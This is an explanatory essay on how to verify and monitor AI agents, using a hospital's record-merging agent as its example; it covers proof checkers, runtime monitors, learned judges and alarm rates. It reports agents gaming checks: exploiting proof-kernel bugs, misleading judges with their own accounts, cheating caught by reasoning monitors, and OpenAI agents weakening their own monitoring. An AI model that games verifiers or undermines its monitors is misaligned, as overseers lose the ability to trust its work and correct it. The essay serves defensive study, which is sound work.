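Alfonseca and colleagues do not think that restricted systems solve the problem for superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. They argue that people would want a superintelligence to work on the hardest problems, such as epidemics and climate change, and that this requires full generality. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, replies that the impossibility argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

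The objection matters less for the hospital, because it can restrict the scripts without limiting how general the agent is. It can accept only scripts written in a simple language without open-ended loops, which is enough for merging records.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system is not enough if the system can rewrite itself, because the certificate would have to cover whatever finite system it turns into. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no method can decide, for every requirement, whether all finite systems meet it. This is a good reason not to extend a certificate to later versions automatically, but the hospital can still check the version it is about to run.

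Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns the code of each version into the code of the next. Under certain conditions, no method can decide for every program whether an update leaves its safety status the same. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

The paper concludes that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe, even if people know that the current one is. This does not follow in general. An update that replaces every program with the same unsafe one meets the theorem's conditions, but anyone can predict that the next version will be unsafe. The conclusion is true of some other update rules, so developers who allow unrestricted changes do face this problem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes.

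Another idea is to have a second AI system supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to understand everything a general system might do must itself be general. If the supervisors also modify themselves, each needs a certificate as much as the system below it, and the top supervisor has no system above it to provide one.

The assumption that supervisors modify themselves is easy to reject, since a developer can freeze a supervisor's code. A supervisor also doesn't need to predict everything the agent might do if the agent must attach a proof to each output. The argument is more convincing as a warning about chains of learned judges, where the last judge may go unchecked.

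### Conservative approved lists

A gatekeeper does not need to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that it must allow, O, from the larger set of all permitted programs, P. The gatekeeper then needs an approved list A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The list contains everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing forbidden. If a program can always determine whether something is on the list, the gatekeeper always reaches a verdict. If the program can only confirm that something is on the list, the gatekeeper eventually approves every program it must allow but may run forever on others. If the gatekeeper must allow every safe program, the puzzle proof shows that no such list exists.

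The hospital could require every merge script to follow one template. Each script would contain a fixed list of record pairs and, for each pair, make a backup and call a standard merge operation. No other commands would be allowed. A simple program could check whether a script fits the template, and the hospital would have to prove only once that such scripts never delete an allergy entry. The template would rule out many safe scripts, but the agent could usually rewrite them to fit. The hospital would still need separate evidence that the records in each pair belonged to the same person.

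The Linux operating system uses this approach for eBPF programs, which extend its core. A verifier accepts only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, even though some of them are harmless.

A crude list can leave out most of the safe machines. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine in a simple finite model and compared the results with a list of the machines that contained no forbidden operation. The list included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of the machines that published nothing included 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. A useful list needs a less restrictive template, which somebody has to design for the task.

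### Requirements that a visible event can establish

The hospital can also change some of its requirements. Pérez-Acle proves that a method can confirm every case of compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events can establish compliance and nothing the program does later can undo it. The hospital could replace "never merges records without a backup", which does not meet this condition, with "makes a full backup before its first merge", which does, because compliance is settled once the log shows a completed backup and no earlier merge. Similarly, it could replace "eventually answers every request" with "answers the 500 requests in tonight's queue".

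The new requirements are easier to confirm because they are weaker. A full backup lets the hospital undo a false merge but does not prevent one, and answering tonight's requests does not guarantee that tomorrow's will be answered. Replacing "never deletes an allergy entry" in this way would mean giving up part of what the hospital wants. For that rule, it would need an approved list or a check that blocks the deletion while the script runs.

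## Outputs that carry their own proof

The hospital could also ask the agent to prove that the script it has written never deletes an allergy entry. This is possible despite the undecidability results, because the agent can choose a script it knows how to prove safe. The hospital needs a precise statement of the requirement and a small, fixed program that checks the proof. It doesn't have to trust the agent, just as no one had to trust the program that returned the factors of 8,051.

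### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, a programming language and proof checker that dates from 2013, is the most popular such system among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A user begins by writing a *statement*. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, give an example about bank accounts, which amounts to this:

for every account a and ledger L, if L does not contain a, then balance(a, create(a, L)) = 0

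In other words, a new account starts with a balance of zero. A person or an AI system then supplies a *proof*, which must cover every possible account and ledger. Lean's *kernel* checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. Lean treats the statement as a type and the proof as an object that must have that type, so the check is similar to a compiler rejecting code that adds a number to a name. If one step is wrong, the kernel rejects the proof, even if the rest looks convincing.

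Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a stricter procedure for them. The user writes the statement in a trusted file and leaves a gap for the proof. The producer submits a file with the gap filled in. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment and accepts it only if:

- the statement and all the definitions it relies on match the user's exactly;
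- every kernel the user has chosen accepts the proof, including independently written ones;
- the proof uses only the axioms that the user permits.

The user still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator and the isolated environment, and assume that no bug affects all the kernels at once.

Lean also doesn't check whether the statement means what the user intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

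### Optimising against a proof checker

Suppose a judge wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 bad scripts, independently each time. An agent that submits 1,000 bad scripts has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.999^1000). A correct proof checker rejects every attempted proof of a false statement, however many the agent submits, because no valid proof exists. Training an agent against such a checker can make it better at finding proofs, but it can't make a false statement pass.

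But real checkers have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, that worked only because of a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report, according to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) says that a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted, even under comparator.

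Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more such flaws, which an OpenAI researcher found using the company's internal models. One of them also affected an independently written kernel, so checkers can share mistakes just as judges can. All three required deliberately constructed input, which a proof written in good faith would not contain. But an agent under strong pressure to get proofs accepted might find such input.

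This is still much better than relying on a reward model. A kernel bug is a specific mistake that developers can correct, after which anyone can recheck all the old proofs. Nobody can correct a reward model's errors one by one this way, and retraining it may introduce new ones.

### Computer-checked mathematics in 2026

Proof checking used to require a lot of human work. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an even larger project, of 43.1 million lines, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The original proof of the classification fills thousands of journal pages. Formalizing it uncovered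 a problem in one published argument, which the team replaced with another route.

The kernel can check these proofs line by line, which no person could do. This is good evidence that an untrusted producer can produce trustworthy results at the frontier of AI, provided that somebody checks what has been proved. Xena points out that the statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

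OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October shows why people need to read the formal statements. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed it did.

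### The Yang–Mills committee

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the strong nuclear force. Here, "exists" means the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving existence is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving a property called the mass gap, remained open.

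OpenAI gave the material to five outside experts under the physicist David Gross. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. In an early statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

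The committee accepted the proof after it passed tests that the committee had devised to be stronger than the one OpenAI proposed. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A valid proof can fall short in this way if the properties it establishes do not single out the right theory.

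The committee also concluded that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. The kernel could not have detected this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas.

The committee kept the material private while it worked, which frustrated many mathematicians. It published the Lean proof on 10 November (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). Douglas and colleagues still think a short delay is valuable, because the proof can then appear with an account of what it does and does not establish, but they accept that the group applying such a policy should not set it. On 25 November they released all the remaining material they held, marked as unassessed and with the known problems attached.

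A hospital can't assemble five leading specialists every time it wants to run a script. But every merge script must meet the same requirement, so experts could examine the statement once, and the kernel could then check a new proof each night.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this arrangement for software in 1996 and called it *proof-carrying code*. It works as follows:

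1. The host, meaning the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer sends a program together with a proof.
3. The host works out from the program and the policy exactly which statement needs a proof.
4. A small checker on the host tests whether the proof establishes that statement.
5. If it does, the host runs the program.

The third step prevents the producer from proving an easier statement. It also protects against tampering. If someone alters the program on its way to the host, the host derives a new statement, and the old proof passes only if it shows that the altered program is safe too.

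### AI-written programs with proofs

For decades few programmers used proof-carrying code for anything complicated, largely because the proofs were so hard to write. AI is changing this. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models received formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs that met them. Their success rates were 82.2% in Dafny, a language whose verifier works out much of the proof automatically, 44.2% in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 26.8% in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score for a single model rose from about 68% to 89% on an easier test, where models only restore missing hints to existing Dafny programs.

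Larger programs are harder to verify because changing one part can invalidate proofs about another. Ye and colleagues tested agents on 43 multi-part programs with 2,705 specifications. The best agent fully solved 27 of the programs, and ten were not solved by any agent. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building the library of shared results they needed. These figures are from August and may already be out of date. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) notes that several established benchmarks for formal reasoning are close to saturation.

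A high success rate can also be weak evidence that programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method with a newer model and found that the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition (a statement of what the program's result must be). The verifier checked that these programs would finish, among other things, but not that they would give the right answer.

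A postcondition can also be too weak. In one example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, in which every verified component had a postcondition tied to a separate specification. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

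*AxDafny* (2026) found a different kind of gap, because its proofs did not cover speed or memory use. Its system verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming tasks, but only 6 of the 52 programs passed the original tests. Of the other 46, 44 failed because they were too slow and two because they used too much memory. The proofs may still all have been valid.

### Three requirements for the merge script

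The hospital's rule that the script must not delete a record without a backup is fairly easy to formalise. Let D₀ be the database at the start, and let Dᵢ and Bᵢ be the database and the backup after the script's i-th command. The requirement is:

for every i and every record r in D₀, r is in Dᵢ or r is in Bᵢ

where a record counts only if its contents are unchanged. The proof is by induction. The statement is true at the start, because every record is in D₀. A command that adds to the backup keeps it true. A command that overwrites or deletes a record keeps it true if the script first confirms that the original is in the backup. Other commands do not touch the records. Because the statement holds after every command, even a crash halfway through can't lose an original record.

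But a nurse might add an allergy to a record after the script has backed it up and before the script deletes it. The new entry would be lost, but the script would still meet the requirement, because the updated version of the record was not in D₀. To prevent this, the hospital would have to lock the records during the run or write a stronger requirement.

A second rule is that the script may change only the tables on an approved list:

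for every table t that is not on the list, t is the same at the end as at the start

The agent can prove this by showing that every write command names an approved table. The proof also has to account for triggers, which are rules that make a database change one table automatically when another changes. If the mathematical description of the database omits them, the proof can be valid while the real script alters a table it should not touch.

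The third rule, that merged records must belong to the same person, resists this treatment. It is easy to write down:

for every merged pair (a, b), person(a) = person(b)

However, the database does not contain the function "person", which connects a record to a human being. Two hospitals could have identical databases in which the same pair of records belongs to a patient who registered twice at the first hospital, but to twins at the second, where a clerk registered one twin under the other's details. The script does the same thing in both, so a proof based only on the code and the data would apply to both. But the statement is false in the second, so no such proof can exist.

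The agent could complete the proof by assuming that records with the same name, birth date and social security number belong to one person. If the agent declared this as an axiom, Lean would list it among the axioms the proof depends on, and a reviewer would at least see it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, extends this approach from software to AI systems that act in the world. Its verifier produces an auditable proof certificate showing that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.

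The guarantee can be a probability, which lets the hospital account for uncertainty about whether two records belong to the same person. Its world model could assume that at most 1 in 10,000 pairs of records that agree on all three details belong to different people. Its specification could allow an average of at most five false merges per 50,000. The verifier would then only have to prove that the script merges only pairs that agree on all three details, since 50,000 × 0.0001 = 5. The hospital would still need evidence for the figure of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, it would have to check about 30,000 such pairs and find no false matches.

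ARIA, a British government research agency, set up the best-known project of this kind, Safeguarded AI, in 2024. The original plan was to develop tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI to produce verified solutions with them, and test these in areas such as power grids. *Provably safe systems* suggests using AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Recent progress has probably improved the verifier most, as the results in mathematics and programming suggest. Progress on world models is harder to measure, because no kernel can compare a model with the world.

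The main objection to the programme is that a proof about a model of a hospital applies to the real one only if the model is accurate, and a real hospital contains tired clerks, failing disks and other software that nobody thought to include. Supporters reply that a world model can be deliberately cautious. If the proof covers everything a clerk might type, the model doesn't have to predict what the clerk will type. Engineers already reason this way when they design bridges for a range of loads. The reply is convincing where people can put limits on what might happen. But if the model has to allow for almost anything, the verifier may be unable to prove that any useful action is safe.

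Critics also doubt that anyone can write a mathematical definition of harm. The usual reply is that a specification for one task does not need a complete theory of human values. For example, the hospital can forbid a script from losing allergy entries or changing billing tables. This approach works for scripts, but much less well for an agent that advises doctors, which may cause harm through misleading emphasis.

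Even a narrow specification can omit something important. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in their benchmark by hand, and still found errors when they let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. The hospital could usefully adopt this check, but it would not reveal a missing requirement, such as protecting the nurse's new allergy entry, because a program can satisfy an incomplete specification without contradiction.

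## Checking each action at run time

A check that runs alongside the script could protect the nurse's new allergy entry, even though the proof did not cover it. Just before the script deletes a record, the check compares it with its backup and refuses the deletion if the two differ. The check doesn't have to work out what the script might do on other nights or with other databases. This is the main attraction of *runtime verification*, which means testing a system against a specification while the system operates. No method can determine for every script whether it will ever delete an allergy entry, but it is usually easy to tell whether a particular command would delete one now.

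A runtime check is easier than a proof but gives the hospital less assurance. With a proof, the hospital knows before the run that nothing will break the rule, while a runtime check may stop the script at 3 a.m. with half of the merges done. The database must also perform the comparison and the deletion in one locked operation so that the nurse can't save an entry between them.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

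Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, describe an arrangement in which one component proposes actions, a second assesses them and a third decides what happens. For each action, a loop of this kind works as follows:

1. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the action before it takes effect.
2. The check evaluates the action against a policy, using the action's details, the current state of the system and sometimes the history of the run.
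3. The system allows the action, blocks it, modifies it (for instance by adding a backup before a merge) or escalates it to a person.
4. A log records the action, the verdict and the version of the policy.

The check's result may also be uncertain. In Malomgré and Simoens's example policy, the system refuses or halts and sends the case for audit if the assessor's uncertainty is too high or if auditors have looked at too few cases of that kind. They imagine a hospital assistant that drafts messages to patients and must say that it doesn't know, or pass the question to a clinician, if either kind of uncertainty is too high. Engineers say that a check that refuses by default *fails closed*.

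Keeping the policy outside the agent also makes the policy easier to update. If staff discover that the agent mishandles twins, they can add a rule the same day without retraining it.

### "Never" rules and "eventually" rules

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and halt the system. The argument is short:

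1. The monitor sees the steps so far, but not future steps or what would have happened in a different run.
2. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.
3. It cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the run might end first.
4. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it.

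Computer scientists call such "never" rules safety properties. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to track only whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor halts the program at the first attempt to send a message.

A monitor cannot enforce a rule that the script must eventually answer every request, because however long a request has waited, the script could still answer it later. A deadline turns this into a "never" rule, such as never leaving a request unanswered for more than an hour. Even then, the monitor can halt a late script but cannot make it answer or keep the hour from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

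A monitor cannot enforce confidentiality exactly either, because it observes only one run and detecting a leak requires comparing runs. Monitors designed to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as never publishing anything after reading the diagnosis table. This is safe but also blocks harmless reports.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to gates that can block one of an AI agent's actions and let the agent carry on. Ray requires a gate to stop every violation and never interfere with a run that would have complied. These gates, too, can enforce only "never" rules. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have come. A monitor that could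 hold each payment until its confirmation arrived would solve this, but only where the payment can wait.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Halting the software that flies an aircraft can be dangerous, unlike halting a merge script, which is usually harmless. For such systems, engineers use the *Simplex* design, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one is about to cause trouble. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. A small piece of verified software lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or remove any. It then checks whether the list is in order, which takes only one pass. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the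 slow program sorts the list instead.

The list ends up correctly sorted whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would be true even if a person did the sorting. The backup also finishes the task, whereas Schneider's monitor can only halt it.

It may be impossible to tell whether a single command to an aircraft is correct. The monitor can instead check whether the aircraft would still be in a state from which the simple controller could recover after the command. If not, it rejects the command. Otherwise it allows the command, even though it may still be wrong. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

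Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part acts in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers planned for. A human operator in place of the simple part might not act in time. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that a car's emergency braking system has to react faster than any driver could, so it can't hand control back to the driver.

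For most merges, the hospital can easily fall back to leaving both records alone and putting the pair on a clerk's list. If the script has already started a merge, the fallback must also restore the records from the backup. Simplex is harder to apply to an agent that answers doctors' questions, because no one has defined the set of conversations from which a simple program could recover.

### Certified traces and evidence of completion

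*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) proposes that an agent submit a plan before it acts. The plan, called a trace, lists the intended steps with the supporting evidence and approvals. A separate certifier issues a certificate, rejects the plan or escalates it, and another component executes only certified plans. The agent may supply evidence but may not certify its own plan.

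The first theorem shows that every executed plan is permissible if the certifier is sound and nothing runs without a certificate. The second covers what actually happens when a plan is executed, assuming also that the system either follows the certified plan closely enough or halts, rolls back or escalates before doing anything irreversible. Both theorems follow almost immediately from their assumptions, so they are best read as a list of what an engineer would have to build. The hard part is building a sound certifier, and the proposal offers a formal framework and research agenda but does not implement one.

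*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes using permission checks and isolated environments to prevent dangerous actions. The system would also accept a task as complete only if there is "hard" evidence, meaning evidence that a program can check without trusting the agent. If an agent reported that it had resolved all duplicates, the hospital would compare the database before and after the run. This would help with the agent runs that misled the judges in the OSReward tests, where the judges often gave more weight to an agent's own account than to the screenshots.

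This is a position paper, and Ng and colleagues did not build the system. They examined 52 publicly reported incidents and judged that working safeguards would have fully prevented 40 and partly mitigated 11. These figures are weaker than they look, because it is easy to describe a safeguard after an incident and because the safeguards they counted include content filters, which make mistakes. Their survey of 12 agent systems is more informative. Eleven recorded the outputs of the agent's tools and nine recorded changes to files, but only two, one of them a benchmark rather than a product, documented a rule that the agent could not finish without passing a check.

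Ng and colleagues accept that many open-ended tasks have no checkable standard. For these tasks, they would check only the effects, so an agent could write a letter freely but would need approval to send it.

### Checks that developers have built

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE. Users write policies in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. One of their rules blocks any action that sends data outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and a secret. FORGE tracks which messages and documents may have influenced each action, so it can apply this rule even if the secret influenced the action through several intermediate steps. Evaluating a Datalog policy on a finite set of facts always terminates, so whether the policy allows an action is always decidable.

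Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, built a check that runs as a separate program and fails closed, so an agent that can't reach the check at startup doesn't start. Their company, ARYA Labs, tested the check on a copy of one of its systems, which can modify its own components. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a lighter tool that checks the file operations, shell commands and database queries of agents on a personal computer.

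| System | Main test result | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Stopped about as many attacks as a stricter method, with more tasks completed | Median 0.19 ms at the monitor and 0.72 ms at the client, with 32 agents |
| Dobrin and Chmiel | Refused all 704 changes to protected components and allowed 296 harmless ones | 99% of requests within 497 ms, with 20 at once |
| *AgentWall* | One wrong verdict in a short list of test commands | Average 0.198 ms |

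Exact rules can be fast enough to apply to every action. The 497 ms figure comes from a comparison under load, and the same software met a 10 ms limit on the company's production machine. It slowed down with 100 simultaneous requests, and Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet measured its performance under sustained heavy load.

AgentWall's mistake was to block a command that deletes a test folder instead of asking the user. Blocking too much is the less dangerous kind of error. Dobrin and Chmiel found a more worrying problem after deployment, when a daily test of the full system revealed nine differences from expected behaviour that an earlier, sampled test had missed. Some came from out-of-date test cases, but others were faults in the program.

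Besides the 704 refusals, the check faced 6,240 hostile requests, and none bypassed it. This result is encouraging but hard to generalise, because the requests came from the company's own list of attacks and were not a random sample of future ones. For the same reason, the rule of three cannot be used to put an upper limit of about 0.05% on the bypass rate. No outside team has attacked the system yet. Although the test shows that the check enforces its policy, it does not show that the policy forbids the right things.

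Whether such checks improve an agent's work depends on the mistakes it makes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a few small rules about tool inputs and database states made an agent safer and more successful by blocking actions that would have silently corrupted the data. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested similar rules on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect. The results may differ because a rule helps only if the agent would otherwise break it fairly often.

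### Monitors that learn

Ray gives three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. It must not exceed a daily limit on transfers to any recipient, send anything after the user withdraws permission, or email personal information to someone not on an approved list. A program can apply the first two exactly by adding up transfers and recording whether permission was withdrawn. The third usually needs a learned judge to decide whether a text contains personal information. In the hospital, a program can check exactly whether the system writes only to approved tables, but not whether records belong to the same person.

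Checking each action instead of checking once at the end of a task does not make a judge more accurate. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 harmless tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that process untrusted data. The judges rated a randomly chosen attacker's goal as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless task between 66% and 86% of the time.

Ray also used a conformal method to set a threshold for each judge. Every judge had to block everything to guarantee that it missed at most 5% of violations. The small sample is enough to explain this. Ray set each threshold using about half of the 35 violations, and even a judge that caught 18 out of 18 could guarantee only that it missed at most 1 in 19, or 5.3%. When the limit was 10%, one judge missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks.

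In a further test, Ray placed two of the judges in front of a small agent and ran it 949 times with each:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one interfered much less, but its improvement was not statistically significant.

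Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. When Ray compared 389 matched runs with and without the larger judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes this to blocked agents trying something else, which may be worse. A hospital therefore can't predict how a gate will perform from the judge's error rates on old logs, and has to run the agent with the gate in place to find out.

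### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose the hospital's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- real alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999
- missed harmful actions: 100 − 95 = 5

The staff receive 1,094 alarms, and about 9% are real. Checking them takes about 91 hours at five minutes each. If the monitor blocks flagged actions automatically, nobody has to read the alarms, but 999 legitimate actions fail. If only ten in 100,000 actions were harmful, less than 1% of the alarms would be real.

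Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few harmful actions. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 1%, there would be about 195 alarms and nearly half would be real. The hospital could also pass every alarm to a second monitor with the original error rates. If the two made independent errors, about 100 alarms would remain and 90% would be real, but missed harmful actions would rise from 5 to about 10. In practice, the second monitor would probably share some of the first one's mistakes, as judges on a committee do.

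The hospital must also decide what happens after an alarm. Suppose an agent attempts 20 harmful actions in a row, and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. If the monitor blocks the actions it catches and lets the agent continue, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one gets through. If the first alarm shuts the agent down, harm occurs only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 5% chance. But this policy would also shut down 18% of harmless runs of 20 actions.

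Published figures for working systems vary with the task. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic had developed to block requests for help with dangerous weapons. The filters raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase in refusals is low enough for a chatbot, but it still means about 380 extra refusals per 100,000 requests.

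A monitor can catch more cheating if it can read an agent's reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor with access to a coding agent's written reasoning caught 95% of certain kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the agent's actions. A hospital would also need the false alarm rate to estimate how many alarms its staff would receive.

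### Late harm and irreversible actions

Some harmful actions look harmless when they happen. Merging twins' medical records may follow every rule in the policy, but the damage appears months later when a doctor prescribes from the combined record. A check during the merge can catch this only if it has evidence about who the patients are. Other harm comes from several steps that are each acceptable alone, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most defences in current agents check individual calls or prompts.

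Mistakes in irreversible actions cannot be corrected later. If a script overwrites a record, staff can restore the backup, but they cannot recall an email that has reached the wrong patient. The hospital could make more actions reversible by archiving old records for 30 days before deleting them, or by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. A person could approve the remaining irreversible actions, as long as there are few enough to read each one properly.

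### Limits on what a check can compute

A hospital with hundreds of rules might want to know whether a given rule can ever apply, since one that never applies may contain a mistake. Ray proves that for some policy languages, no method can determine this for every set of rules. A language has this problem if it includes two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A method does exist for a restricted language whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits. That language can still express spending caps and a ban on acting after the user withdraws permission.

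Filters that judge the meaning of a text can also miss harmful prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. And if the proposed action is to run a script, checking exactly what it will do can take about as long as running it. A fast filter can refuse whatever it cannot assess, but it may then refuse a great deal.

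### Protecting the check

Sha requires that faults in the complex part not corrupt the simple part. This is harder to ensure with an AI agent, because the agent may be able to write code and change settings. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of their activity. Dobrin and Chmiel argue that an agent can always reach a check inside its own program. Their design keeps the check in a separate program and signs its log with an additional key that the check does not hold, so that outsiders can detect tampering. The design still relies on the people who hold that key, who can authorise bad actions by signing a bad policy.

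The agent must also have no way around the check. *guardscope* (2026) notes that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. It identifies 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight common designs for placing controls along them. A hospital that checks every call to its merge tool may not notice that the agent can also edit the database directly. The simplest solution is to give the agent no database password and let only the checked tool connect to the database.

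A check that fails closed also adds a point of failure, because if it crashes, the agent can't do anything until someone repairs the check. A night without merges does the hospital very little harm, but an agent that handles urgent prescriptions would need a simple backup, which could be just a pharmacist with a telephone.

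## Monitoring sequences, combinations and drift

A check that reviews every action can still miss harm caused by a combination of acceptable actions. The agents and programs that a hospital connects may also affect each other in ways that nobody tested, and any of them may change after the hospital approves it. The phrase *compositional dynamics* has no settled technical meaning, but here it means how the effects of steps, components or agents develop as they combine over time.

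Neumann and Singh call a similar idea a "cascade" in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a third drafts a crisis response. The passing remark leads to a formal report, although no single component has obviously failed.

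It helps to separate three problems:

- steps that are harmless alone can cause harm in sequence;
- components or agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together;
- a system or its surroundings can change after approval.

### Read, export, delete

Suppose the hospital's agent does the following while it looks for duplicate records:

1. It reads 200 pairs of records, including the patients' diagnoses.
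2. It exports a spreadsheet of the pairs to a company that cleans data for the hospital.
3. It deletes its working files, including the hospital's only copy of the spreadsheet.

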